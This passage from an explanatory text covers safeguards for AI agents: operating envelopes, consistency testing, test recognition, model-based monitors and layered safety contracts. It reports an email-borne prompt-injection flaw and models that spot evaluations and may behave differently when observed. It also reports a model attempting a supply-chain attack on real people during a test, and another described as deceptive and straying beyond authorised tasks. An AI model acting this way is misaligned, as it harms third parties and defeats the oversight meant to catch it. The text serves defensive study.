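A language model produces text in response to text. An *agent* is a language model that can also use tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, to carry out a task in several steps. Developers can put the same kinds of safeguard around an agent as around a runway detector, but OOD detection is harder to define and limits on the agent's actions matter more. Test results are also harder to interpret, because the model may recognise the test.

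### What counts as unfamiliar text?

The runway system's developers knew exactly which images they had trained the network on, so its OOD detector had a clear reference. Leading language models learn from a vast amount of text, and their developers disclose little about what it contains, so a company that builds a service on such a model usually can't tell whether a request resembles the training data. The model's developer could check, but would find similar text for almost any ordinary sentence.

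As with images, how unfamiliar an input looks is a poor predictor of error. A question about a shop's returns policy may contain only common words, but the model can't answer it reliably if the policy is newer than its training data. The model may also have no difficulty with an odd-looking message full of spelling mistakes.

The company can instead use its own records to compare each request with earlier requests to the same service. This might detect a sudden wave of messages about a faulty product. It measures how often the service has handled similar requests, which is easier to interpret than a request's distance from an undisclosed training set.

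Text can also contain instructions, and an agent may follow them even if they come from a stranger. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. An office assistant routinely reads email, so a detector that looked only for unusual kinds of input could easily have accepted the message.

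### An envelope for a refund agent

A general assistant has no natural operating envelope, because people may ask it about anything. A company can still give one to a particular deployment by deciding which tasks, tools and data to allow. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, define an *autonomy envelope* as

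$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{w})=(L,\Pi,H),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the system's estimate of current conditions, $L$ is the degree of autonomy, $\Pi$ is the set of permitted actions and tools, and $H$ is how long the agent may work before a checkpoint.

Suppose an online shop's agent answers customers and may issue refunds of up to €100. Its envelope might look like this:

| Part of the envelope | Limit | How the shop enforces it |
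|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Orders, deliveries and returns | Instructions to the model and a filter for other topics |
| Tools | Read an order, message the customer, issue a refund | The agent has no access to other tools |
| Data | The signed-in customer's orders | Database permissions |
| Amount | €100 per order | The payment software adds up all refunds on the order |
| Length | Ten tool calls, then a person takes over | A counter outside the model |

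The payment software can enforce the limit exactly, whatever text the model produces, but the wording of the limit matters. If it applied to each refund instead of each order, the agent could refund a €160 order in two payments of €80.

The limit on tasks is weaker because a program has to interpret language to apply it. Bensalem and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models failed to recognise 12% of requests outside their permitted subject, and 71% when the testers disguised the requests. Newer models may do better. Even so, a shop that doesn't want its agent to change prices should withhold the tool for doing so as well as telling the agent not to.

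This kind of envelope limits how much harm errors do more than how many occur. If the agent misreads the returns policy and refunds a €60 kettle that the customer broke, the refund passes every check in the table. If the agent handled 2,000 requests a day and wrongly gave refunds on 2% of them, averaging €40 each, the shop would lose €1,600 a day and no alarm would go off.

The limit per order also does little against a common cause of many wrong refunds, such as a faulty update to the agent's instructions. Such an update could lead the agent to refund every customer, at a cost of up to €200,000 in a day. A daily limit of €5,000 would contain the loss, provided enough staff were available to handle refunds after the agent reached it. The shop could also tighten the envelope when conditions worsen, for example by lowering the limit per order to €20 while its fraud-checking service is down.

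### Right once or right every time?

Testing within this envelope has to measure consistency as well as average accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related versions. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

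The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the versions in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. When one success in several tries was enough, they scored 100%. The models therefore had the necessary abilities but did not use them reliably.

Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, so these figures don't measure error rates on easy questions in general. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a text-only refund agent wouldn't need it.

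Two models with the same average score can differ in ways that matter for the operating envelope. According to *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), one model may answer a narrow set of questions dependably, while another answers a broader set but only in certain wordings. Suppose model A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in every wording and gets the other 30 wrong, while model B answers all 100 correctly in seven wordings out of ten. Both score 70%. Developers could eliminate A's errors by restricting it to those 70 questions, but they couldn't eliminate B's by restricting its subjects.

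Inconsistency is more serious for an agent, because a task may need many correct steps in a row. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step task succeeds $0.97^{20}\approx54\%$ of the time. An agent may notice and correct some mistakes, so the real figure could be higher. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), seven models each attempted about 100 programming tasks five times. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit on all five runs.

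The shop's developers should therefore present each test complaint in several wordings, several times each, and record the share of complaints that the agent decides correctly every time. A customer who is refused a refund may ask again in different words, so a single wrong approval can lose the shop the money.

### When a model suspects a test

A test predicts behaviour in service only if the model behaves similarly under test and in service. This is reasonable to assume for a runway detector shown realistic images. But a language model may detect signs of a test, such as invented data, inconsistent replies from a simulated tool, or an obstacle that seems designed to prompt misbehaviour, and then act on what it infers the testers want.

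The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. This figure measures how often the model raised the possibility, not whether it was certain or changed its behaviour. The rate during real work matters too, because a model that suspected a test just as often there would not be distinguishing tests from use.

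In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. Suppose developers see no failures in 3,000 independent trials of such a model. Normally they could put a 95% upper limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the trials, only the other 120 provide evidence about how it behaves without that suspicion, and the limit rises to about 2.5%. The number of useful trials could be even lower. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's warning that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

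Reasoning about being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reason this way heeded warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were still useful for comparing models even though they gave the wrong failure rate. OpenAI also monitors real use and has other agents search for failures, since fixed tests can't cover everything.

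Bad behaviour in a test deserves attention even if the model believed that nothing was real, because a deployed model could wrongly conclude that it is in a test and behave the same way. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, against real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

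This asymmetry makes testing more useful for stopping a release than for justifying one. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

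OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's assessment that the model performed similarly to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising them as tests. Its scores are therefore somewhat weaker evidence of alignment than the earlier model's.

### Rules and second models as monitors

Written rules work well for checking an agent's actions because tool calls are structured data. A rule can compare a proposed refund with the price of the order and look up whether the parcel arrived. Another could raise an alarm if the agent's messages promised a refund but its tool calls never issued one. Bensalem and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a system of such rules that stopped programming agents from taking unsafe actions in over 90% of cases.

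It is hard to write rules that check meaning, such as whether a reply would mislead the customer. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor, which reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Their tests indicate that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening. Unlike a camera model, an agent may also be able to take actions that affect its own monitors.

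A second model is a useful monitor only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
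| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

In one pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, or roughly 3,100. They gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of these, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the models.

Suppose a monitor answers each question itself and raises an alarm if its answer differs from the agent's. The share of the agent's errors that it misses is

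$$P(\text{monitor wrong}\mid\text{agent wrong})\times P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{both wrong}).$$

If the monitor is wrong on half of the questions that the agent gets wrong, it misses $0.5\times0.6=30\%$ of the agent's errors at the Helm agreement rate of 60%. If wrong answers were random, it would miss about 17%.

Buying the monitor from another company only slightly reduces the chance that it shares the model's errors. On Helm, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers about two percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often even when they came from different developers. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this last pattern, because two models that both answer correctly are then marked as sharing an error. Such questions would make up a larger share of the apparent errors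 of accurate models.

Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. Used as monitors, such judges would miss errors by weaker models and raise false alarms about stronger ones. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of model and judge against known correct answers.

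More recent results show both shared and separate weaknesses. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra correlated at only 0.42 across tasks. They differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT ahead on six, so each model could presumably catch some of the other's mistakes. But both models scored below 60% on 20 tasks.

*AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether models can express advanced mathematics in the proof-checking language Lean. All nine models solved 129 of its 341 tasks, and no model solved another 59. If the models failed independently and all nine solved the same task this often, they would all fail a given task with a probability of at most about one in 800 million. On the 57 tasks from five of the benchmark's textbooks, GPT-6 Astra solved 43, and none of the other eight models solved any of the remaining 14.

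These benchmarks measure whether models can do a task, and checking completed work is often easier than doing it. A monitor might flag a wrong refund that it would have issued itself, especially if it is given the returns policy. The shop can test this by running the monitor on a collection of the agent's real mistakes and counting how many it misses.

### Three layers of contracts

Bensalem and colleagues propose a more formal way to combine safeguards for agents. Each layer has a *contract*, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee. If the assumption holds, the layer provides the guarantee with a stated probability. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

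Their example is a language model that controls a care robot. A caregiver asks the robot to visit three residents and bring water if they need it, without disturbing anyone's rest. The *user layer* checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot observes its surroundings, and rejects a visit during rest hours. The *operational layer* then checks current conditions, and blocks a visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The *functional layer* controls movement, and stops the robot if a resident steps into its path.

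The system counts as safe only if all three guarantees hold:

$$P(\text{safe})=p_U\times p_{O\mid U}\times p_{F\mid OU}.$$

Here $p_U$ is the probability that the user layer's guarantee holds, $p_{O\mid U}$ is the probability that the operational layer's holds given that the user layer's does, and $p_{F\mid OU}$ is the probability that the functional layer's holds given that both others do. With the paper's illustrative figures, their product is $0.95\times0.94\times0.96\approx0.857$.

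In this kind of layering, each layer checks something the others don't, so all of them must succeed and their success rates multiply. Three layers that each succeed 99% of the time give a safe result about 97% of the time. When several monitors look for the same error, the miss rates multiply instead. A strong functional layer can prevent a collision but can't make up for an unauthorised visit, so the design still needs backup within each layer.

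The illustrative figures also conflict. Bensalem and colleagues use a second exact formula for the same probability and get 0.826. The first calculation implies that the user and operational layers both fail in 4.3% of cases, while in the second they assume 2%. The conflict shows how easily separate estimates can contradict one another, but it doesn't affect the argument for three layers.

Bensalem and colleagues argue from three premises that at least three layers are needed. Someone must authorise the plan before the agent observes the world, because physical actions are hard to undo. Nobody can know whether current conditions are acceptable until the agent observes them. Nobody can know whether a movement is safe until it is under way. Each premise requires a check at a different time, so the conclusion follows almost immediately from them.

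The premises fit a robot better than a refund agent. The agent has to read the order before anyone can tell whether a refund is authorised, but reading it moves no money, so authorisation can wait until just before the payment. One check can then cover the customer's identity, the state of the order and the amount. A refund also involves no continuous movement, although the running total of refunds is similar, because checking a single payment can't reveal it.

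Bensalem and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and reply that a single component performing several checks in sequence is a layered design with hidden boundaries. This makes their claim very hard to refute, because any working alternative can count as a three-layer design. Their practical advice is sounder. They recommend that the checks report separately so that an assessor can measure how often each one fails.

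According to the paper, those rates are difficult to measure. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, so the steps are not independent trials. If one language model supports several layers, a single fault may affect them all. The framework also doesn't yet cover agents that exchange messages, where one agent may mislead another even when no single instruction looks malicious.

### Can anyone write contracts for open-ended work?

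A contract needs a guarantee that someone can check, such as "no refund above €100 per order". Such a guarantee is hard to write when the shop asks an agent to make its website clearer for customers. Many different plans could be right, and the shop may not know what it wanted until it sees the result. Describing the intended result completely in advance would take much of the work that the shop hoped to delegate.

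Bensalem and colleagues list translating informal intentions into checkable rules as an open problem. They also want contracts under which a small departure from the assumptions causes only a small loss of safety. That requires a measure of how far apart two meanings are, which doesn't yet exist for the range of things language models handle. "Refund all damaged orders" and "refund all delayed orders" differ by one word but could send payments to entirely different customers.

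Developers could ask another language model to judge whether a plan matches the request. The guarantee would then depend on the judge's accuracy, and the judge may make some of the same mistakes as the agent. Its measured accuracy would apply only to the kinds of task it was tested on, while open-ended work keeps producing new kinds.

The difficulty is smaller for contracts about what an agent must not do. The shop can forbid its website agent to spend money, email customers or publish a page without approval, and it doesn't need to define "clearer" first. Testing and human review are still needed to check the quality of the work, but these guarantees cover many of the most harmful mistakes.

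How well such prohibitions work depends on the tools. The refund agent has three narrow tools, and software can check every call. A programming agent usually has a tool that runs any code it writes, so a list of permitted tools hardly restricts it. Its developers instead have to restrict the code's access to things like files, network addresses and passwords.
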